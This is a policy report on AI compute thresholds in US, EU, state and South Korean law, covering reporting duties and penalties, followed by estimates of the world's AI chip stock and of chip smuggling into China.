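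Counting the compute used to run a model toward the legal total would be hard, because it depends on how each customer uses the model, which the developer can't know at release. Two companies could run identical copies, one generating short answers and the other making thousands of attempts per question, and only the second would exceed the threshold. The 2025 paper suggests a second, lower threshold for training compute as a partial fix.

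The cost of extra running compute gives some protection, because that compute has to be bought again for every task, whereas training happens once. Heavy use is therefore more plausible for a few valuable jobs than for a mass-market product, though a serious attacker might need it for only one job. Heim and Koessler also noted that some enhancements work better on larger models, so models trained with more compute would stay ahead even as all models improved. Still, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats the objection, alongside distillation and cheap fine-tuning, in its account of how thresholds erode.

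### From capability to risk, and the problem of small specialised models

The second step of the argument is weaker than the first, because harm depends on many things besides a model's ability. Hooker points out that a threshold treats two models trained with equal compute alike, even if only one has had safety training. Heim and Koessler accept this and add that risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well prepared their targets are.

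They reply that a filter can make mistakes if a more accurate check follows. Under the AI Act, a developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. This is a fair answer for models the filter wrongly catches, but it helps less with models the filter misses, because the regulator must first find out about them in some other way.

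Compute thresholds most clearly miss specialised scientific models. When researchers set MegaSyn, a tool for designing drug molecules, to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. These included known chemical agents and new compounds that it predicted to be at least as deadly. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, also used far less compute than a leading language model.

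The 2023 US executive order tried to address this with a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Hooker reports that one model, xTrimoPGLM, soon exceeded it sixfold without seeming clearly more dangerous than its predecessors. She also notes that a developer could easily avoid the rule by keeping biological data below half of the training set, so that the general threshold of 10²⁶ would apply instead. Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter science model, could already work with biological sequences even though it wasn't trained primarily on them.

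Heim and Koessler were unsure that compute thresholds suit biology at all. Specialised biological tools need roughly a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to cover them would also cover a great many laboratories. Data quality also matters more for these tools, and researchers know less about how their abilities grow with compute. It seems better to concede that a general threshold can't cover specialised models, and that rules for them need to start from what the models are for.

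This objection has had little effect on the laws. In September 2024, California's Governor Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill with a threshold of 10²⁶, partly because it focused on large models when smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous or more so. Exactly a year later, he signed a different AI safety law with the same threshold.

### Knowing the figure in advance

The third step has held up best. A large training run costs so much that the developer plans its chips and data in detail and can calculate the expected compute before it starts. A law can therefore require precautions during training, such as protecting the model's weights from theft. A cloud provider can also check compute use without seeing the data or the model's design.

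Hooker complained in 2024 that the laws did not specify what to count. For example, they did not cover mixture-of-experts models or models that pass from one developer to another. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines have since settled many of these cases for the EU. Products that pass each request through several models are still a problem, because every model might be below the threshold while the product is highly capable.

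Knowing early whether a model will cross the threshold also lets a developer plan around the law. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn worry that some companies will stop training just short of the threshold and release models that are more error-prone as a result. Heim and Koessler are less concerned, because a developer that cuts compute without changing its methods also makes the model less capable and usually less risky. Under a benchmark threshold, a developer could deliberately make its model score badly without making it less capable. But their argument depends on the methods staying the same. A developer that switches to distillation can cut its own compute and keep much of the larger model's ability.

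### How many models the lines will catch

A first filter should leave a regulator with a manageable number of models. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast that there would be between 103 and 306 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. They projected the total compute that developers would use for training each year, then divided it among models of different sizes according to the pattern in earlier years.

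| Threshold | Known or estimated, July 2024 | Epoch AI's data, April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | One officially reported, several more estimated | About 30 | 165 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | None | 2 | 81 |

The July 2024 figures come from Heim and Koessler, and the one officially reported model was Inflection-2. The April 2025 counts are 20 months old and too close to the forecast's starting point to test it. If the counts grew at a constant percentage rate from there to the forecast's medians, there would be about 65 models above 10²⁵ and 11 above 10²⁶ in December 2026. If newer counts are far higher than that, the forecast was probably too low.

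Kumar and Manning also expect each year to bring more newly covered models than the last. They warn that this could strain regulators and burden a growing number of developers. The burden may grow more slowly than the number of models, because one company can release several similar models and reuse much of its paperwork. Still, the EU set its threshold to cover a handful of unusual models, and a threshold that covers 165 would no longer serve that purpose.

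### Other possible triggers

Capability tests are the obvious alternative to a compute threshold, since they measure something closer to risk. They could detect an efficient small model or a heavily improved old one. But a developer can't test a model before training it. It is also hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, because small changes in the wording of a question can change the result. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute first, to select which models to test.

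Heim and Koessler also considered "effective compute", which adjusts a model's training compute for improvements in methods. In principle, this would keep the threshold from becoming outdated as training gets more efficient. But calculating it requires a test for comparing old and new methods, and researchers haven't agreed on one. Heim and Koessler advised against using effective compute in regulation for the time being.

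Company size and spending are simpler tests. California adds further duties for developers above its compute threshold that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The revenue test exempts small firms from these duties, but it could also exempt a start-up that has raised billions of dollars and has little revenue. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn cite a 2025 Senate bill version of New York's RAISE Act, which required both 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in compute costs. The bill also covered models distilled from a model that met both tests, which closes one gap in a threshold based only on compute.

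As chips improve, a fixed spending threshold lets developers use more compute before the law applies to them. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, $100 million paid for about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. They cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, so the same sum would buy nearly 3 × 10²⁶ operations in late 2026. This effect limits the number of developers covered, but it also exempts larger and larger models.

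Legislators can instead keep the compute threshold and update it. Both the AI Act and the 2023 executive order let officials do this, and California requires a review of its definition by January 2027. Hooker prefers a threshold that moves automatically, like the EU's poverty line, which is set at 60% of median income. She would give extra scrutiny to the top 5–10% of each year's models, ranked on an index that combines compute with other measures of risk.

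Kumar and Manning modelled a simpler moving threshold, which covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is 14 to 16 newly covered models a year from 2025 to 2028, a workload that a regulator could plan for. However, the threshold rises with each new largest run, so a new model that would have been covered last year may not be covered this year, even though it is no safer. Developers would also need to know how much compute the largest run used, which its owner may prefer not to publish.

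The newest proposal is to use loss. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the post that released OpenAI's figures, for loss as a common measure across companies and a basis for shared safety standards. Companies would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not pass a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss has an advantage over compute because it improves when methods improve. Mowshowitz (2026) supports loss as one measure among several in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, and quotes a commenter who prefers it to compute alone for this reason.

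In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, but he also sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, so GPT-4o and o3 would score about equally. Lorica notes Anthropic's further concern that a cap on pre-training would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. A legal limit would also require developers to measure loss on the same text. OpenAI measured its loss on private code, and another developer's score on different text would not be comparable.

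## Who must report training compute, and to whom

Among the laws in force, only the EU's AI Act requires developers to record their training compute and report it to a regulator. California, New York and South Korea use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which developers their laws cover, but require those developers to report other things, mainly safety plans and serious incidents. The US government collected reports from large developers in 2024 under a 2023 executive order that has since been revoked, and it currently has no compulsory reporting scheme.

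When a law uses compute only as a trigger, developers do the calculation themselves. If the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, a company that calculates 9 × 10²⁵ files nothing, and the regulator never sees the arithmetic, including any choices about synthetic data or reinforcement learning that kept the total below the threshold. If the law requires developers to report the figure, officials can at least question it or compare it with what they know about the developer's hardware.

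The table compares the main laws and proposals. Its last column covers checks on the compute figure, not on the model's safety.

| Law and status | Trigger | Training compute figure required? | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Confidentiality | Maximum penalty | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | Model: 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if trained mainly on biological sequences. Cluster: 10²⁰ operations per second | Not by name, but cluster owners had to report capacity | Developers and cluster owners to the Commerce Department | Ongoing | Under the Defense Production Act | Under the Defense Production Act | Inspection power in the same Act |
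| BIS proposal (2024, not finalised) | 10²⁶ operations; 10²⁰ per second for clusters | Same subjects as the order | Developers and cluster owners to BIS | Quarterly | Protected under the Defense Production Act | Civil and criminal penalties | Follow-up questions; inspection power |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Notification: 10²⁵ FLOP. Documentation: general-purpose models | Yes | Developers to the European Commission | Notification: two weeks. Documentation: on request | Officials must protect trade secrets | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None routine; the Commission can demand records |
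| California SB 53 (in force) | More than 10²⁶ operations | No | Developers to the public and the Office of Emergency Services | Incidents: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Redactions allowed; incident reports exempt from public-records requests | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | More than 10²⁶ operations | No | Developers to the public and the Department of Financial Services | Incidents: 72 hours | Redactions allowed | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |
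| South Korea's AI Basic Act (in force) | 10²⁶ FLOP plus other criteria | No | Developers to the Ministry of Science and ICT | Set by ministry notice | No specific rule for these filings | 30 million won (about $20,000) | None routine; the ministry can investigate |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | More than 10²⁶ operations | No | Developers to the public and a new Commerce official | Incidents: 72 hours. Registration: yearly | Redactions allowed, but the official gets the full text | $1 million per violation per day for most reporting duties | None; auditors check safety plans |

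### The 2023 executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to collect information under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand records from industry for national defence (Federal Register, 2023). Companies that were developing large models, or showed an intention to, had to report their current and planned training activities, how they protected those activities from attack, who owned and held the models' weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to get dangerous behaviour out of a model.

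That list doesn't include the total number of operations used in training. The Commerce Department could probably have asked for it anyway, since "any ongoing or planned activities related to training" is a broad phrase. The order was much more explicit about hardware. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster had to report its existence, location and computing power. Unlike the order, the other laws in the table put duties on developers but not on companies that only own the machines.

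The order's thresholds were to apply only until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions, which it then had to keep up to date. A separate part of the order dealt with cloud companies' foreign customers.

### How many chips make 10²⁰ operations per second

The order's cluster test had three parts. The machines had to be in a single data centre, and the network connecting them had to carry more than 100 gigabits per second. Together they also needed a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second "for training AI". The order didn't name a number format, so Nvidia's peak speeds for the H100 give two answers:

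16-bit: 10²⁰ ÷ (989 × 10¹²) ≈ 101,000 H100s

8-bit: 10²⁰ ÷ (1,979 × 10¹²) ≈ 50,500 H100s

Whether the owner of 70,000 H100s had to report therefore depended on the number format, which the order did not specify. The 8-bit reading seems to fit the wording better, because the test uses a theoretical maximum and developers can train models with 8-bit numbers. Nvidia also advertises double the 8-bit speed with "sparsity", a mode that skips some multiplications by zero. Using that speed would lower the reporting threshold to about 25,000 chips, but developers seldom train large models this way, so it would be hard to call it a speed for training AI.

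The cluster threshold was high compared with the model threshold. The 16,384 H100s that trained Llama 3.1 405B have a combined 16-bit peak of 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, about a sixth of the cluster threshold. At 40% utilisation, they would reach the model threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 179 days. A developer could therefore have trained a reportable model on a cluster too small to require reporting, and officials would have had no cluster report to compare with the model report.

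The threshold also applied to each site separately, so a company with 60,000 H100s at each of two sites would have stayed below it at 16-bit precision, even if it used both sites to train one model.

### The BIS plan for quarterly reports

BIS started collecting information before it had a permanent rule. On 26 January 2024, it sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing large models or planning to. Its proposed rule, in the Federal Register (2024), would have made this survey quarterly. Each report would have covered the past quarter and plans for the next six months, so BIS would often have known about a large training run before it began.

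The proposal kept the order's main thresholds but tripled the minimum network speed for clusters to 300 gigabits per second, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. A cluster with a slower network would not have met the threshold, however many chips it had. Companies would also have had to answer follow-up questions from BIS, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

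A company that had reported once would have had to keep filing after it fell below the thresholds, until it had sent seven quarterly reports with nothing new in them, which takes nearly two years. This would have made it harder for a developer to go untracked between two large training runs, though it seems excessive for a company with nothing to report.

Because BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, it justified the rule mostly in terms of military supply. It wanted to know how many US companies were developing such models or had the hardware to do so, and whether the models were reliable enough for defence equipment. The Act also gave the proposal its confidentiality rules and its strongest means of checking reports. It allows the government to inspect a company's records and premises and take sworn testimony, so officials could in principle have compared a report with the training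 logs. According to Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*, companies that failed to comply would have risked civil and criminal penalties, and BIS expected the rule to affect only a few well-resourced companies.

BIS accepted comments on the proposed rule until 11 October 2024. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed it as a proposal the following month (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule.

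Executive Order 14148, which President Trump signed on 20 January 2025, revoked Executive Order 14110. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) contains the order, which lists 14110 among its revocations, and a letter in which Trump told the Speaker of the House that 14148 had revoked it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* instead names Executive Order 14179, probably because that order, which came three days later, told agencies to review what they had done under 14110.

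### The EU's two compute duties

One of the AI Act's two provisions on training compute requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that includes the computational resources used for training, such as the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), along with training time and energy use. The European Commission's guidelines use 10²³ FLOP as a rough guide to which models are general-purpose, so the requirement also covers models trained with far less compute than the most advanced ones. Developers must provide the documentation if the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, or a national authority asks for it, but they don't have to submit it routinely. Developers that release their models under free and open-source licences are exempt, unless the model is in the Act's most advanced class.

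A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold for the most advanced class, or of learning that it will. The notification must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition for that class, which for most models means the compute estimate.

The two-week count starts as soon as a developer knows that its model will pass the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that has reserved 16,384 chips for months knows this from the start, so its two weeks can run out before training begins. At 40% utilisation, the Llama cluster would have passed the threshold about 18 days into training, so a developer that started the count only then might not notify anyone until about a month into the run.

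The Commission must publish and update a list of the models in the most advanced class, while protecting trade secrets. The public can therefore see which models are listed without learning their training compute.

Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP also have safety duties, which most leading companies meet by following the EU's Code of Practice. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, METR's guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign and must show its compliance another way. Signing doesn't affect the duty to document compute, which comes from the Act itself.

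The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, restrict it or withdraw it from the EU market, and impose fines. It can also fine a developer for supplying incorrect or misleading information, including a false compute figure. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

These powers don't give the Commission an independent measurement of training compute. Testing a model doesn't show how many operations went into training it, so the Commission would need chip-hours, logs or invoices, and most of these would come from the developer it was investigating. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU, the US and the UK all depend on developers' self-reported figures, and that none has set up an independent technical way to verify them.

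### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes pre-training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. According to the statute's definitions, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, the law covers a developer once it starts training such a model.

The same definitions seem to exclude most companies that build on someone else's model. A company is a "frontier developer" if it has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. A start-up that fine-tunes another developer's 10²⁶-operation model on a few hundred chips has not used that much itself. The European Commission's one-third test gives a similar result, though California's wording is more open to dispute because it counts the original training run toward a model's total.

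SB 53 does not require developers to include the compute figure in any of the documents it mandates. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of their risk assessments for models they use internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

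Kodama and Chen quote the penalty clause, which allows fines of up to $1 million per violation but names only large frontier developers. A smaller company above 10²⁶ operations must also report incidents, but it doesn't appear to face this fine for failing to report them.

A developer's own staff are the people most likely to expose it if it wrongly claims to be below the threshold. California protects employees from retaliation if they report their employer to the government with reasonable cause to believe it has broken a state law. This would cover an engineer who saw a training run pass 10²⁶ operations while the company published nothing, and who reported it. The EU has had enforceable protections for people who report AI Act violations since August 2026, and the AI Office accepts reports through an online tool.

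New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended law is much closer to California's SB 53 than the 2025 Senate bill was. It drops the bill's $100 million compute-cost test and uses SB 53's $500 million revenue test for large developers. Kodama and Chen describe two main differences from SB 53: developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and their safety frameworks must be more detailed. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Large developers must also tell that office who owns them, but not how much compute they used.

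Illinois joined the two states when it passed a frontier safety bill shortly before June 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree, which the government can change without passing a new law. The decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP of cumulative training compute. To be covered, a system must also meet criteria for how advanced and how risky it is, whereas in California compute alone is enough.

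Companies with such systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and set up a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. They must send the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. The Act does not require them to report the FLOP total, but a company needs to know it to work out whether the duty applies.

The penalties are tiny compared with the EU's. The ministry can investigate suspected violations and order companies to correct them, and a company that ignores an order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000). The government has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A fine of that size is negligible for a company that can afford a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so its reputation and its relationship with the ministry are probably stronger reasons to comply.

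### The 2026 proposals in Congress

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, provides for voluntary federal reviews of advanced models. It does not require licensing or approval before release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A compulsory federal scheme would probably require an act of Congress.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June for comment before its formal introduction (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would have required safety frameworks from frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual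 revenue, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. It would also have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, which several AI safety groups opposed.

In July, the sponsors introduced H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a separate bill based on part of the draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Its model threshold is more than 10²⁶ operations, and its wording on counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning is almost the same as SB 53's.

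The bill then sorts developers by revenue and spending over the previous three years:

| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Report on each new model; report incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework; hire an annual auditor; register |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed organisation for continuing assessment |

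These tests partly close the gap in California's law for start-ups with large investments and little income. A company with $60 million in revenue and $1.2 billion in AI spending over three years would be large under the bill but not under SB 53. A company with no product and almost no revenue would fall outside the large tier however much it spent, because the bill also requires a minimum level of revenue.

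Neither of the bill's two main lists of what developers must disclose includes the compute figure. The report on a new model must give its release date, supported languages, intended uses and risk assessments, among other items. The registration statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people. Since the official in charge would publish a list of registered companies, outsiders could infer that each had trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, but they couldn't tell how many more.

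The annual auditor and the licensed organisations would have better access. The auditor could see any records reasonably necessary for its work, and the licensed organisations could see unredacted material, so either might come across the training logs. But the bill doesn't tell either of them to recalculate the training compute. The auditor would check whether the developer followed its safety framework, and the licensed organisations would judge whether the framework and other precautions are adequate.

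A developer that failed to register would also be hard to find. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) mentions no reports from cloud providers or cluster owners, which the 2023 order used as a second source of information. Operating without registration carries a fine of $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. That fine alone wouldn't much deter a company in the large tier, which has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years, although failing to publish a framework could cost it up to $1 million a day.

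An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, would review the thresholds at least every two years. This official could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even though the bill directs the official to consider improvements in algorithms. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with 10²⁵ operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models.

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, independent audits and incident reports. The sponsors' summary names the laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. Federal officials would gain audits and emergency powers that those states lack, including the power to temporarily suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Act would not give them a record of training compute, which the California and New York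 laws don't require either.

LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows that the House sent the bill to two committees on 23 July. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to consider amendments in September. He also wanted new rules on containing models, after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LegiScan's September record listed no further action.

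Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that Senate negotiators were drafting a different approach, which would make developers design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models, and companies could challenge its decisions in court. The draft would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities, but the senators had not published a text by mid-September, so it was unclear whether they would define those models by compute. Any bill that the current Congress hasn't passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

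## Counting the world's AI chips

A developer's chips limit how much computing power it could have used for training, whether or not it reports a figure. The chip stock is the number of AI chips that exist at a given time, worldwide or in one country or company. Nobody has an exact count. Epoch AI has the most complete public estimates, which it bases mainly on sales figures. Estimates for China are especially uncertain because some of its chips are smuggled.

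### Made, sold, installed and working

Chips made, chips sold, chips installed in a data centre and chips still working are four different totals, and the gaps between them can be large. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Those chips count as made but not as installed. Whether they belong in a count for China is debatable. In UN trade data, Hong Kong and the mainland are separate customs territories, according to AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025).

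According to the notes to its *AI Chip Sales* database, Epoch AI tries to count chips that buyers have received and could install. Its total is therefore higher than the number of chips switched on. The total also includes chips that owners have retired, but this probably matters little. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, chips more than three years old make up only about 6% of all the computing power ever sold, so subtracting them all would barely change the total. They would make up a larger share of the number of chips, because older chips are slower.

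### Three units

The simplest unit is the chip, but it can be ambiguous. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had shipped six million Blackwell processors. He was counting the two pieces of silicon in each package separately, so Epoch AI records the figure as three million.

A raw count also treats fast and slow chips alike. Epoch AI's preferred unit is the H100-equivalent:

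H100-equivalents = number of chips × (chip's peak 8-bit speed ÷ H100's peak 8-bit speed)

In one row of its data, 147,645 A100s from early 2022 count as 46,554 H100-equivalents, or about a third of an H100 each. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You) counts the roughly 800,000 Google TPUs shipped in the third quarter of 2026 as two million H100-equivalents, which makes each of those TPUs equal to about eight A100s.

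US export rules use a third unit, total processing performance (TPP). It multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. For an H100:

16-bit: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

8-bit: 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

The answers match because halving the bits doubles the speed. TPP therefore avoids the problem of the 2023 executive order, whose cluster threshold depended on an unstated number format. Researchers who compare speeds alone still have to choose a format. IFP, a US think tank, estimated that with no exports or smuggling, the US would have 21 to 49 times as much 2026-produced AI compute as China, depending on whether IFP rated Blackwell chips by their 4-bit or 8-bit speed.

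All three units ignore memory. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with earlier export rules, by cutting its arithmetic speed but not its memory:

| | H100 | H20 | H20 as a share of H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 989 | 148 | 0.15 |
| TPP | 15,800 | 2,400 | 0.15 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 4.0 | 1.2 |

For training, where arithmetic is usually the main limit, a developer would need six or seven H20s to replace one H100. Running a model can depend more on memory speed. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 70 gigabytes, and the chip has to read nearly all of it from memory to generate each token for a single user. An H100 could do that at most 48 times a second, and an H20 at most 57 times. When a company serves many users at once, the chip can read the parameters once for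 the whole group, so arithmetic speed matters more and the H100 is faster again.

H100-equivalents measure training capacity reasonably well but some kinds of inference poorly. Epoch AI also publishes an index of inference performance that accounts for memory and the links between chips. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents, as measured by that index, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing speed grew only 2.6-fold.

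### Evidence for a count

| Evidence | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Company revenue and sales statements | Chips sold | Prices and the mix of models are partly guesswork |
| Export filings | Shipments out of the US | They don't show later moves or retirements |
| Customs statistics | Value of goods crossing a border | They record servers, not chips |
| Inventory logs | Chips at one site on one day | The operator writes them, and few must report them |
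| Satellite and power data | A site's size and electricity supply | They don't identify the chips inside |

Sales figures are the best evidence of how many AI chips there are worldwide. Nvidia reported about $263 billion of revenue from AI computing products between February 2022 and October 2025. For each quarter, Epoch AI splits this revenue among chip models using Nvidia's comments to investors, then divides each model's share by an estimated price. It attributes about $126 billion to the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. At roughly $30,000 a chip, that would be 4.2 million chips.

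Huang said that Nvidia had sold four million Hoppers outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI's full model estimates 4.3 million, which is slightly too many, and 2.5 million Blackwells, about 15% fewer than Nvidia's figure of three million. These errors are small for an outsider's estimate, though Nvidia is the company that discloses the most.

The figures for Amazon are much less certain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* starts from two data centres built for Anthropic, which together have about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips. It assumes these sites hold perhaps half of all the Trainium2 chips in use, which would make 2.6 million in total. A share of 40% would raise the total to 3.25 million, and a share of 60% would lower it to about 2.2 million.

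Export filings contain exact quantities, but they cover only goods leaving the United States. TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan, and sellers can ship them from there to a third country without using an American port. Customs statistics cover more routes but give less detail. AEI calculates that the US must import, on net, around 15% of the world's chips of all kinds, yet it accounts for only about 3% of world chip imports in official data. That figure leaves out chips inside phones, computers and servers, which enter the country under other headings.

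Epoch AI estimates how much AI compute each country has by combining customs records from many countries with domestic production. According to its *AI chips* page, the US has received 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 and China about 10%, including the chips China produces itself.

Of these records, only an inventory can show that a chip has left. BIS's validated end users, the foreign data centres that must keep inventory logs, report to it every six months. If a serial number appears in one report and not in the next, BIS can ask where the chip went. However, many chips can be smuggled between reports. US prosecutors allege that one scheme sent $510 million of servers to China in April and May 2025 alone.

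An inventory can show that a company's sites hold fewer chips than its import records suggest. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nobody has proved that the other roughly 50,000 went to China.

Satellite images can show buildings, substations and cooling equipment at sites whose owners disclose nothing. A modern AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, and the whole site needs roughly twice as much power as its chips, so a 100-megawatt data centre could hold about 50,000. Estimates of computing power are rougher because chips vary in efficiency. Nvidia's B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the older A100.

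Researchers can trace only a small part of the stock to particular sites. Air Street Press's *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) lists 460,904 deployed Hopper chips and 1,328 being installed, about 12% of the four million that Nvidia had sold outside China by October 2025. The Federal Reserve (2026) used similar cluster data in a note on AI investment and treated the Chinese figures as a lower bound.

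### The latest estimate of the world's stock

The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Nvidia accounted for about half of the chips and more than 66% of the computing power. Google was second by number of chips, and most of its TPUs went into its own data centres.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. A later Epoch AI report describes 660,000 H100-equivalents as roughly 3% of the world's stock, which implies a total of about 22 million at the end of 2025. Rounding and newer sales data could explain the difference. If the stock has since grown as fast as quarterly sales, it would be around 40 to 55 million by the end of 2026.

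Most of Epoch AI's estimates for individual chip types have a 90% range that extends by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. For an estimate of one million chips, that range is about 670,000 to 1.5 million. The estimates are precise enough to show how fast the industry is growing, but not to show that 50,000 chips have gone missing.

### Smuggled chips

In May 2025, Huang told reporters there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December 2026, he told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled", referring to computers containing Nvidia's chips. Caro (2026) quotes both statements in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*. Before the second statement, researchers had published several estimates of how many chips had been smuggled.

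An often-repeated figure is that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. It appears in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Tavenner attributes it only to "one estimate". The most likely source is Epoch AI's median of 466,000 chips, because the researcher she interviews then names Epoch AI and CNAS, a Washington think tank, as the groups that have modelled smuggling. ChinaTalk, a newsletter, gives a closer figure of 452,000, but that is in H100-equivalents, and its count of actual chips is 378,000.

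| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | Chips, total | H100-equivalents, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate |
| ChinaTalk | Based on CNAS | 216,000 | 378,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 280,000 | 466,000 | 663,000 |
| Epoch AI's 90% range | 66,000–440,000 | 110,000–751,000 | 211,000–1.1 million | 294,000–1.6 million |

(Epoch AI's yearly medians don't add up to its total, because the median of a sum is not generally the sum of the medians.)

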